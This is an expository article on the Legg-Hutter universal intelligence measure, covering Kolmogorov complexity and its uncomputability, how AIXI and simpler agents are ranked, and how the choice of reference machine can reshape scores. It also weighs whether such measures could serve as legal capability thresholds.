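# Computable measures of universal intelligence and their use as capability thresholds

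## Agents, environments and program length

Universal intelligence is a proposed measure of general ability that gives any agent, whether a chess program, a dog or a person, a single number. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it roughly as the agent's average success across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting more. No algorithm can calculate that number, so other researchers have proposed computable versions, and tests that estimate a score from a sample of environments. This work raises the questions of whether a single number can express a machine's general ability without relying on human tests, and whether a law could use such a number as a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a legal duty begins.

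The more familiar approach is to give machines the tests that psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten areas of human cognition, each worth 10% of the total, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. A score of 100% represents the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so the scale stops at about the level where a regulator worried about superhuman systems might want to start measuring. Legg and Hutter had earlier objected to IQ in particular because it scores a person relative to a population. A population of machines would keep changing as technology advanced, and some machines would be many orders of magnitude ahead of others, so Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale.

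Both of them also contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report that places machine intelligence on a continuum whose theoretical endpoint it calls Universal AI. The report defines superintelligence informally, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Turning such a continuum into something a statute could cite takes a good deal of formal work, starting with defining what it means for an agent to do well in one environment.

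### The cycle of action, observation and reward

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing. An environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent and environment take turns, starting with the environment, and produce a history of observation, reward, action, observation, reward, action, and so on. For every possible history, the policy assigns a probability to each next action, and the environment assigns a probability to each next pair of observation and reward. The definition of an agent doesn't depend on how it works inside, so a person pressing keys can be one.

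The reward is a number between 0 and 1, and it takes the place of the instructions in a human test. A tester cannot assume that an arbitrary machine understands language, so the tester rewards the right behaviour, as a dog trainer does, and leaves the agent to work out what earned the reward. As Legg and Hutter acknowledge when they discuss animal tests, this method tests both whether the agent can find out what the task is and whether it can solve it. A low score may reflect trouble with either.

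In an environment with two buttons, pressing the left one always gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right one always gives 0. An agent that always presses left collects 1 per press, and an agent that presses at random collects 1/2 per press on average. A third agent presses right ten times and then always presses left. Over a long enough run it collects far more than the random agent, but over the first ten presses it collects nothing. Its rank therefore depends on the weight given to early rewards relative to late ones.

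The standard way to settle this is discounting. Pick a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward at step *i* by γ to the power *i*, so that later rewards count for less. The agent's value in the environment is then

V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which keeps V between 0 and 1, and E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might do in the agent or the environment. With γ = 0.9, the agent that always presses left has value 1, the random agent 0.5, and the slow starter 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With γ = 0.99 the slow starter rises to about 0.90 and overtakes the random agent. Neither the agents nor the buttons have changed.

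The expectation matters because many environments involve chance. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, guessing "one" wins half the time and the other two guesses win a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If the coins are biased, a good agent should notice after a while and change its guess. The framework requires only that a program can calculate a computable environment's probabilities, so this game qualifies even though no program can predict the tosses.

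γ is awkward for a universal measure because it fixes an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. An agent with γ = 0.95, for example, plans about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter considered a discount of 1/*i*², under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, but they chose the simpler option of dropping the discount and admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value is then the expected sum of rewards. The two-button environment qualifies if the left button gives a reward of 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. The preference for early reward is now part of each environment and can differ between environments.

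### Program length as a measure of simplicity

An agent's value in one environment is little evidence of its general ability, and there are infinitely many environments, so a total score cannot give them all the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. Applying the principle to arbitrary environments requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on personal taste, and the usual candidate is the length of a computer program.

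A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so in the theory length is defined relative to a fixed universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program that any other computer can run. For present purposes, the reference machine is a programming language that everyone has agreed to use. A later section discusses how much the choice of machine matters.

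Programs here are strings of bits and must be self-delimiting, so the machine can detect where a program ends from its bits alone. No complete program is therefore the beginning of a longer one. A crude way to make content self-delimiting is to write a 1 for each of its bits, then a 0, then the content itself, so 101 becomes 1110101. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Levin, Gács and Chaitin introduced the self-delimiting version of the theory between 1974 and 1975.

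The weighting depends on programs being self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the start of another. A program of length *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If every bit string counted as a program, the 2ⁿ strings of length *n* would together weigh 1 for each *n*, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. If programs are self-delimiting and a machine reads random coin flips until it has read a whole program, it reads a given program of length *n* with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It cannot read two different programs in the same run, because neither is the start of the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the weights.

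The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print *x* and stop. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because its program needs a loop and the number one trillion, which takes 40 bits to write in binary. A trillion coin flips will almost certainly have no program much shorter than the record of the flips, because there are 2ⁿ strings of length *n* but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits. At least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of those strings therefore have complexity *n* − *c* or more, a standard bound stated in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With *c* = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. An environment is itself a program, so it has a complexity in the same sense, and the two-button environment's is very low.

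### Why no program can compute K

Running all programs in order of length and stopping at the first that prints *x* is not a reliable way to find K(*x*), because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them in advance (the halting problem). A short argument shows that no other method can compute K(*x*) for every *x* either.

1. Suppose that some program does compute K(*x*) for every string *x*.
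2. Build it into a larger program that goes through all strings, shortest first, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than *n*. The search must succeed, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and so only finitely many strings have a complexity of *n* or less.
3. Count the bits in the larger program. The calculator and the search loop take a fixed number of bits, *c*, whatever *n* is. Writing *n* in self-delimiting form takes about 2 log₂ *n* more.
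4. The string that comes out has complexity greater than *n*. But the larger program has just printed it, so its complexity is at most about *c* + 2 log₂ *n*.
5. For large *n* both cannot hold. If *c* is a million and *n* is two million, a program of little more than a million bits has printed a string that needs more than two million.

So the calculator in step 1 cannot exist. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes the argument as a formal version of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase of twelve words that seems to define it. Kolmogorov stated the result in 1965 without a proof. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, traces the first written proof, with a "perhaps", to a survey by Zvonkin and Levin, and gives a stronger theorem: no program can return the right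 complexity on any infinite set of strings, even if it may stay silent on all the others. (Shen and Vitányi prove these results for plain complexity, which drops the self-delimiting rule, but the reasoning carries over.)

### Approaching K from above

K can still be approximated from above. The first estimate comes from running every program up to about the length of *x* for a thousand steps each and taking the length of the shortest one that has printed *x*. If none has, the estimate is the length of a program that simply quotes *x*. Repeating this with a million steps, then a billion, can only lower the estimate, which equals K(*x*) after some finite time. Vitányi points out that a general test for whether that time has come would make K computable, so no such test can exist. A long wait without improvement doesn't prove that the estimate is final either. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation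 of the Two-Part MDL Code*, describe the same problem in choosing statistical models by code length, where the next shorter code may take arbitrarily long to appear.

File compressors are a practical form of this search, but the upper bounds they give can be very loose. An ordinary compressor finds no regularity in the first million binary digits of π, yet a short program can print them. Vitányi defends using compressors on natural data by assuming that such data contain mostly the kinds of regularity a good compressor finds and nothing like the digits of π. That seems reasonable for text or genomes, but less obviously so for the set of all computable environments, which includes every such exception by definition.

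Complexity is much harder to bound from below than from above. Shen proves that any computable lower bound on complexity never exceeds some fixed value. Similarly, a given formal theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain constant, which Shen roughly estimates to be no more than 100,000 for most natural choices. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, but the theory cannot prove it. For a measure that weights environments by simplicity, finding a short program can therefore show that an environment deserves at least a certain weight, but there is generally no way to show that it deserves no more.

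### Defined, computable and feasible

Arguments about whether universal intelligence is "computable" often run together three properties that a quantity may or may not have.

A quantity is defined if its definition gives it exactly one value. K(*x*) is defined once the reference machine is fixed, because it is then a particular whole number, whether or not anyone ever learns which one.

A quantity is computable to any chosen error if an algorithm can take any tolerance and, in finite time, return an answer guaranteed to lie within it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call such a quantity "estimable" because they find "computable" ambiguous. They distinguish this from limit-computability, a weaker property in which successive answers converge on the truth but nobody knows how close the current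 one is. K has only the weaker property, and allowing a larger fixed error doesn't change that. If an algorithm could always get within 1,000 bits of K, subtracting 1,000 from its answer would give a computable lower bound that grows without limit, which Shen's theorem rules out.

A computable quantity can still take too much time and money to compute. For example, the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within a million steps is exactly computable, because one can run every candidate for a million steps and then stop. But for a typical string of 300 bits, the search has to work through roughly 2³⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10⁹⁰, and no computer will ever do that. The size of a compressed file has all three properties and takes moments to find, but it is a different quantity from K.

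To apply a legal threshold, a regulator has to decide whether a system is above or below it, with a known margin of error and before a deadline. Legg and Hutter name the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity, K, as the main drawback of their measure. Levin complexity, which adds a term for running time to the length of the program, is computable, but finding its exact value can still take an impractically long search.

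## The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

### From a survey of definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter published a short description of their measure in 2005, a longer one in 2006 and the full paper in 2007. They start from definitions of intelligence given by experts, mostly psychologists. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) quotes six, and the survey eventually covered some 70, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). The definitions include W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems".

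Legg and Hutter found that most of these definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Words like "profit" imply success, and success implies a goal. The emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance, so its ability has to cover a range of possible situations. Legg and Hutter combined these features to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

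The survey provides less support than it may seem to, because Legg and Hutter built the sentence from ten definitions they had grouped together as similar, then argued that the others were compatible, too vague or mistaken. For example, they rejected the idea that intelligence means doing well with limited resources. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their measure therefore has no term for the computing power an agent uses.

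The formula derives from a way of ranking agents that Hutter had described before the survey. That ranking put AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, at the top. The survey shows that the formula also fits a common view of intelligence.

### The formula

The score of an agent with policy π is written Υ(π), with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

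V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ and represents the "ability to achieve goals". The set E represents the "wide range of environments" and contains every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter considered admitting every possible rule for assigning probabilities, but many such rules have no finite description, and no computer could run a test on them.

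An environment μ includes everything outside the agent, so the environment for chess contains the rules, the opponent and the scoring. Legg and Hutter number the environments in a list, and the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints μ's number. Their measure weights each environment by 2^(−K(μ)).

Υ is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random, where each environment's probability equals its weight. If the weights add up to less than 1, the draw sometimes yields no environment and the agent gets no reward. Since no environment gives a total reward of more than 1, Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

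The measure depends on the cap on total reward. If an environment gave a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent did, its total without a cap or a discount would be infinite, so every agent would have an infinite score and tie. Requiring only finite totals would not be enough, because an environment with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a reward of 2²⁰⁰ would outweigh all the simpler ones. With a cap of 1, each environment contributes at most its weight.

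### A specialist and a generalist in three environments

Suppose E contains only three environments. The first is the two-button game from the previous section, in which pressing left gives 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second and so on, and pressing right gives nothing. The second, adapted from an example by Legg and Hutter, rewards alternating between the buttons. From the second press on, it gives 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, but only when the press differs from the one before. The third is a game of chess, with a reward of 1 for a win. Their complexities are 3, 5 and 12 bits respectively, values invented to keep the arithmetic short.

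The specialist always wins at chess and presses buttons at random in the other games, where it earns half of the available reward on average. The generalist never wins at chess, but it learns. In the two-button game it guesses once and then always presses left, so its expected reward is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. In the alternation game it needs two guesses to find the pattern, so its expected reward is 3/8 + 1/4 = 0.625.

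| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Alternation | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4096 | 1 | 0 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.0784 | 0.1133 |

The generalist scores much higher. Perfect chess adds only 0.0002 to the specialist's score, so an agent that pressed and moved at random throughout would score almost as high as the specialist. If the program for chess were a more realistic 1,000 bits long, the weight of chess would be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

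The result depends on the program lengths. If the program for chess were 4 bits long, the specialist would score higher, at 0.1406. A programming language with chess built in as a short command would shorten the program in this way, so a separate section covers the choice of reference machine.

### How Legg and Hutter rank sample agents

Legg and Hutter compare a series of agents to show that the measure puts them in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". Next they discuss Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays one complex game very well and fails at everything else. They give it a very low score but never say whether it is above or below the random agent's. That would depend on what Deep Blue does in environments other than chess. If it acts at random in them, its chess gives it a higher score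 than the random agent, but if it always repeats one move, it could score higher or lower.

Legg and Hutter rank a basic learning agent above Deep Blue. The agent keeps a table of which action has yielded the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. They argue that it beats the random agent in almost all environments and so scores higher.

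The paper's own alternation game shows a gap in that argument. The basic learner has no record of its previous action and usually repeats a press that has earned a reward, but repeating earns nothing in this game. The random agent switches half the time, so it should do better. The overall ranking may well be right, but "almost all environments" doesn't establish it, because the exceptions could be simple environments with large weights.

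An agent whose table covers the last two steps learns to alternate. Legg and Hutter rank it above the basic learner because, they reason, it can also pick up every regularity that the basic learner can. Their reasoning is plausible, but a bigger table takes longer to fill, so the agent may earn less than the basic learner in environments that give most of their reward early.

An agent that also looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still. On a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom always earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earn about five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

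Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to tell which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They don't rank humans at all. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they think people might do no better than some learning algorithms.

At the top of the ranking, however, the claim follows from the definitions. AIXI starts with every environment in E, each weighted by 2^(−K). After each observation and reward, it updates the probability of each environment, considers every possible continuation, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This strategy maximizes the expected reward from the lottery described above, which is Υ, so no agent can score higher than AIXI.

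In the three-environment example, the same reasoning leads to a simple plan. The agent presses left first. If that earns a reward, it keeps pressing left, and if not, it starts alternating. If a chessboard appears, it plays to win. This plan collects all the available reward, for a score of 0.1565.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that AIXI ranks highest only if it and the measure share the same reference machine. Hutter also proved that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. That excludes environments where one early mistake cannot be undone, since an agent that has to learn by trying may make such a mistake. Later results on badly chosen reference machines, covered in the next section, further limit the significance of the top score. No computer can run AIXI. Google DeepMind's 2026 report, discussed in a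 later section, also uses the Legg-Hutter score.

### Four reasons why no program can compute the score

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) treats finding a substitute for K as the key challenge. But a computable substitute alone would not make the score computable, because three other obstacles would remain.

1. No program can compute the weights, since each one depends on K.
2. The sum has infinitely many terms. This would be harmless if the tester knew how much weight was still missing and could stop once it was small enough. With weights of 2^(−K), however, the total weight of all strings is uncomputable too. Anyone who could calculate it could refine the estimates of K until too little weight was missing for a given estimate to change, and would then know K.
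3. The interaction never ends. If an environment has given 0.4 after a million steps, up to 0.6 may still be to come. Discounting would solve this problem: with γ = 0.99, everything after step 459 is worth less than 1% of the maximum.
4. No program can decide which programs belong in E. Take any program *p*, and build an environment that gives no reward while it runs *p* in the background, one step per turn, and gives 1 on every turn after *p* stops. This environment respects the cap only if *p* never stops, so a general test for valid environments would solve the halting problem. A program may also loop forever without producing its next reward, and no general test can detect that either.

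Legg and Veness call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach its value but never with a known margin of error. Their practical test, AIQ, needs a separate fix for each of these problems.

Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, though nobody can fully check this. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think intelligence should likewise have the strongest clean definition available, with tests that improve over time. This is a good reason to keep the definition, but it doesn't show that any particular test is sound.

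### The case for weighting by simplicity

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, and equal weights would defeat the measure's purpose anyway, as Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) also note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. The "no free lunch" theorem holds, roughly, that no method outperforms any other on average when all problems count equally. Some critics have concluded from it that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because they don't weight environments equally.

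Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because, they argue, an agent never knows which environment it is in, and an intelligent one uses Occam's razor to choose among the hypotheses that fit what it has seen. A test should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster.

Legg and Hutter use a game to show that an intelligent choice can have a bad outcome. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the money for a "yes" and loses it for a "no". By round 13 an intelligent player will say "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Their measure also favors "yes", because it gives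 more weight to games with shorter programs, and the same game without the shooting has a shorter program. If the exception takes 20 more bits, the harmless version gets about a million times as much weight.

The measure weights environments by their complexity, not their difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure is complex even if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter use this weighting because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment, and a hypothesis can be complex even when the best response to it is trivial.

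### Does the score depend only on simple environments?

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the others determine the score almost completely. He gives no proof, and these simpler environments could still be numerous, since there could be more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits.

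Whether 100 bits is the right cut-off depends on how the reference machine encodes programs. Each extra bit halves a program's weight but can double the number of programs, so these effects may nearly cancel. Suppose for simplicity that every program describes a different environment. With the crude code from the previous section, which uses two bits for each bit of content, programs longer than 100 bits hold about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the total weight. If only a program's length is written in that code and its content follows as plain bits, the share is about 1.3%. Alexander's claim holds well enough in both cases, but in the second the longer programs could still matter when two agents have nearly equal scores.

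Some concentration of weight is unavoidable, because whenever infinitely many weights have a finite sum, a finite set of environments holds 99% of the total, or even 99.99%. The objection therefore has to be that the measure concentrates weight on the wrong finite set. Legg and Hutter accept that short programs contribute by far the most, and consider an agent already impressive if it handles most simple and moderately complex environments.

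*Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests that a more realistic test could measure complexity relative to some body of world knowledge. An environment that takes thousands of bits to describe from scratch might take few bits given an encyclopedia. This would give more weight to tasks people care about, but someone would have to choose the encyclopedia, and the measure was meant to avoid such choices.

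Alexander's own proposal uses votes instead of numerical weights. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. To count infinitely many votes without letting one environment decide the result, he needs a free ultrafilter, which is a rule for which sets of voters count as winning. Such rules exist, but it is provably impossible to give an explicit example of one. Alexander acknowledges that the Legg-Hutter measure is more tractable than his own.

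The objection is strongest at the upper end of the scale. As the chess example suggests, two agents that are equally good at short puzzles but differ greatly at some task with a 1,000-bit program could have scores that agree to hundreds of decimal places. The better agent would score higher, but by a margin too small for any test to detect.

### Are simple environments more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people differ enormously in what they mean by it. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and note that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, as when particles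 form galaxies and molecules form mammals. They accept a narrower defence from machine learning theory, that simple hypotheses help a learner to predict well whether or not the truth is simple.

Kolmogorov complexity partly answers the charge of vagueness, since it is exact once the reference machine is fixed, but the choice of machine is still vague. On the question of truth, Legg and Hutter could reply that their weights only need to reward a sensible way of reasoning and don't have to match how common each environment is. But it is hard to see why that reasoning would be sensible if simple environments were no more common than complex ones, unless the narrower defence is enough.

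Dominitz and Manski also observe that the formula has the form of a Bayesian average, with weights set by a subjective probability distribution. Decision theory has criteria that need no such distribution. Maximin ranks actions by their worst possible result, and minimax regret ranks them by the largest gap between what they achieve and what the best action would have achieved. Dominitz and Manski discuss these criteria as ways of choosing actions, which leaves open whether either could replace the weights in a score for agents.

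Neither worst-case reward nor maximum regret can rank agents over the full set E. For example, an environment can work like a combination lock with two buttons that gives no feedback until the 20th press, then gives a reward of 1 if the sequence was correct. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, so any agent enters at least one of them with a probability below one in a million. If that sequence is the correct one, the agent's expected reward is almost 0 and its regret is almost 1. Longer sequences bring the reward arbitrarily close to 0 and the regret arbitrarily close to 1, so every agent has the same worst case and the same maximum regret.

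The criteria are useful only once someone has narrowed the list of possible environments. Dominitz and Manski consider this narrowing central, and tentatively describe intelligence as the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. They admit that the meaning of "realistic" is unresolved, so their approach also depends on a judgement made outside the mathematics.

Their criticism still limits what a Legg-Hutter score can mean. The score is an average under one chosen set of weights, and it predicts real-world performance only to the extent that real tasks resemble the environments with the most weight.

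### Goals that are not a single number

The formula also assumes that every goal is given as a number to maximise, but many are not. A translation, for example, should be accurate, readable and quick, and combining these into one reward requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for speed. Whoever writes the environment makes that decision, and an agent that would strike a different balance scores lower.

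Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. If one button always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, both have an expected reward of 0.5, so the measure gives a cautious agent and a gambler the same score. Alexander considers environments that can also give negative rewards, and compares an arbitrary agent with a copy that stops playing as soon as it has collected a total of 1. The copy keeps its winnings, while the original may go on to win more or lose everything. He argues that which of them is more intelligent ought to depend on how averse to risk we are. Legg and Hutter avoid this particular case by allowing no negative rewards, so stopping early can never help.

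The size of the rewards is partly arbitrary. Alexander points out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000, or by 0.00001, doesn't change the task. The cap of 1 only limits how far rewards can be scaled up. A version of chess that gives 0.001 for a win adds a thousandth as much to the score as an equally complex version that gives 1.

Legg and Hutter's main defence is that intelligence without a goal would have no observable consequences. Schaul and colleagues more cautiously allow that some intelligence may be purely contemplative, but adopt a numeric reward "for practicality" because they can't conceive of measuring an agent with no goals. A number is also flexible because it can stand for gold mined, games won or favourable ratings. E contains environments for every computable way of trading one aim against another, and the weights determine how much each trade-off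 counts.

Legg and Hutter also concede that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and that a more accurate model would put it in a separate goal system. They don't let the agent control its reward, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum. But an agent may not care about a reward that comes from outside it. A person who finds the buttons boring may score no better than someone who can't work them out.

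## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

In the previous section's example, the chess specialist overtakes the generalist if the program for chess takes 4 bits instead of 12. That program's length depends on the reference machine, which someone must choose before scoring any agent. The usual argument that the choice hardly matters is weak in this case.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

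The argument rests on the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets U run programs written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for *x* makes a program for *x* on U. The same interpreter works for every *x*, so *c* doesn't depend on *x*. Another constant applies in the opposite direction.

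*Law without law* (2017) describes how algorithmic information theorists use such inequalities to justify picking an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything relative to it. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) reports that Legg and Hutter reasoned the same way but cautioned that the choice can affect agents' relative intelligence.

The theorem implies that the choice of machine matters little for long data. If a string has a complexity of a million bits, a 1,000-bit interpreter changes that by at most 0.1%. The same is true of Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by considering all programs and giving shorter ones more weight. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that on a computable sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of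 the sequence's complexity. A different machine therefore adds only a constant to the bound on errors, and this matters less as the sequence grows.

The Legg-Hutter measure has no growing sequence and puts K in an exponent, so a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. The theorem guarantees only that an agent's score on U is at least 2⁻ᶜ times its score on V. With *c* = 20, a score of 0.5 on one machine guarantees a score of only about 0.0000005 on the other. An interpreter for a practical programming language is usually far longer than 20 bits. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that two agents rank in the same order on both machines.

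### A one-bit program for chess

Hibbard shows that the choice of reference machine can shift the weights so far that a single environment almost entirely determines the score. For any environment μ and margin ε, he constructs a universal machine on which every agent's score lies between V/2 and V/2 + ε, where V is the agent's value in μ alone.

He starts with an ordinary machine and picks *n* large enough that 2⁻ⁿ < ε. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" runs μ, and every old program still works if it has *n* + 1 zeros in front. Programs that start with between 1 and *n* zeros followed by a 1 never halt. μ now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than ε. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything the old one could.

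If μ is the chess environment from the previous section and *n* is 10, the specialist's score rises from 0.0784 to 0.50004, while the generalist's falls from 0.1133 to 0.00006. Running an old program on this machine takes only 11 extra bits, so scores can change this much even when the constant in the invariance theorem is small.

Concentrating the weight this way also weakens the link between the score and intelligence. Alexander proves that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence, because for every agent there is another that ignores all observations and rewards, repeats the first agent's actions in order, and earns the same total. For example, if a chess program always answers the same moves in the same way, an agent that replays the winner's moves from an earlier game scores as well as the player who won it.

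### Machines on which AIXI does badly

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, also depends on a reference machine, because it uses the environments' weights as its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter studied what happens when that machine is badly chosen, considering deterministic agents and discounted rewards.

Leike and Hutter's main tool is the universal mixture, a weighted average of all the environments that gives each one a positive weight. A mixture behaves like a single environment, and an agent's score is its value in that environment. Leike and Hutter treat choosing a mixture as choosing a reference machine. They show that scaling down all the weights in a universal mixture and giving the freed weight to one environment produces another universal mixture. The definition of universality allows one environment to have 99.9% of the weight.

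On any given machine, every score satisfies

0 < L ≤ Υ(π) ≤ H < 1

where L and H are the lowest and highest scores that any agent can approach. No agent scores 0, because some environment always gives the full reward, and no agent scores 1, because another never gives any. Scores don't have to fill the space between L and H. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

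Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI perform badly. They start with any computable policy π (such as always pressing the left button), any universal mixture ξ (xi), and any ε greater than 0. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward after the first deviation. The new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

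Suppose AIXI has followed π so far. The punishing environment and ξ have predicted exactly the same observations, so their relative weights have not changed. If AIXI keeps following π, it expects the same future reward as under ξ. If it deviates, the punishing environment gives no reward, and ξ, which has ε/(1 + ε) of the total weight, can contribute at most that fraction of the maximum reward. Following π is therefore the only optimal action whenever π's expected future reward under ξ is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI can abandon π only when that expectation is 1% of the maximum or less.

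A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of them right, while random guessing gets half. The prior doesn't have this effect if the agent cares only about its next reward, because the prospect of losing later rewards can't influence it.

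A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent may never see what another action would have led to. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that for AIXI, "there can be no invariance theorem". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can help, and cite BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the machine. To explore, though, BayesExp has to take actions it knows will probably lose a lot of reward. Exploration improves the agent but doesn't change the weights in the score.

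### What this means for scores

A discount makes distant rewards negligible, so AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can come within any chosen ε of π's value in every environment. Leike and Hutter combine this with the result that, for every policy and every ε, some computable policy has a score within ε of that policy's score. The computable policy stores the original policy's actions for the first *k* steps in a table and then repeats one action forever. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the 459 steps from the previous section are enough. Even if each step had only two possible combinations of observation and reward, the table would need more than 10¹³⁷ entries, so the result doesn't show that anyone could build such an agent.

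Three corollaries follow.

1. Fix the machine used for scoring. For any ε there is a second machine such that AIXI built on it scores less than L + ε. Some computable policy scores almost as low as possible, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate it.
2. Fix AIXI instead. For any ε there is a scoring machine on which it scores at most ε, while the best agents score at least 1 − ε. Almost all the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other first action forever.
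3. Take any computable policy, including one that does nothing. For any ε there is a machine on which it scores more than H − ε, because AIXI has the top score there and behaves almost exactly like it.

The third corollary doesn't guarantee a high absolute score, because H itself may be low on that machine. But a machine that puts almost all the weight on an environment rewarding the policy's first action would give the policy a score close to 1.

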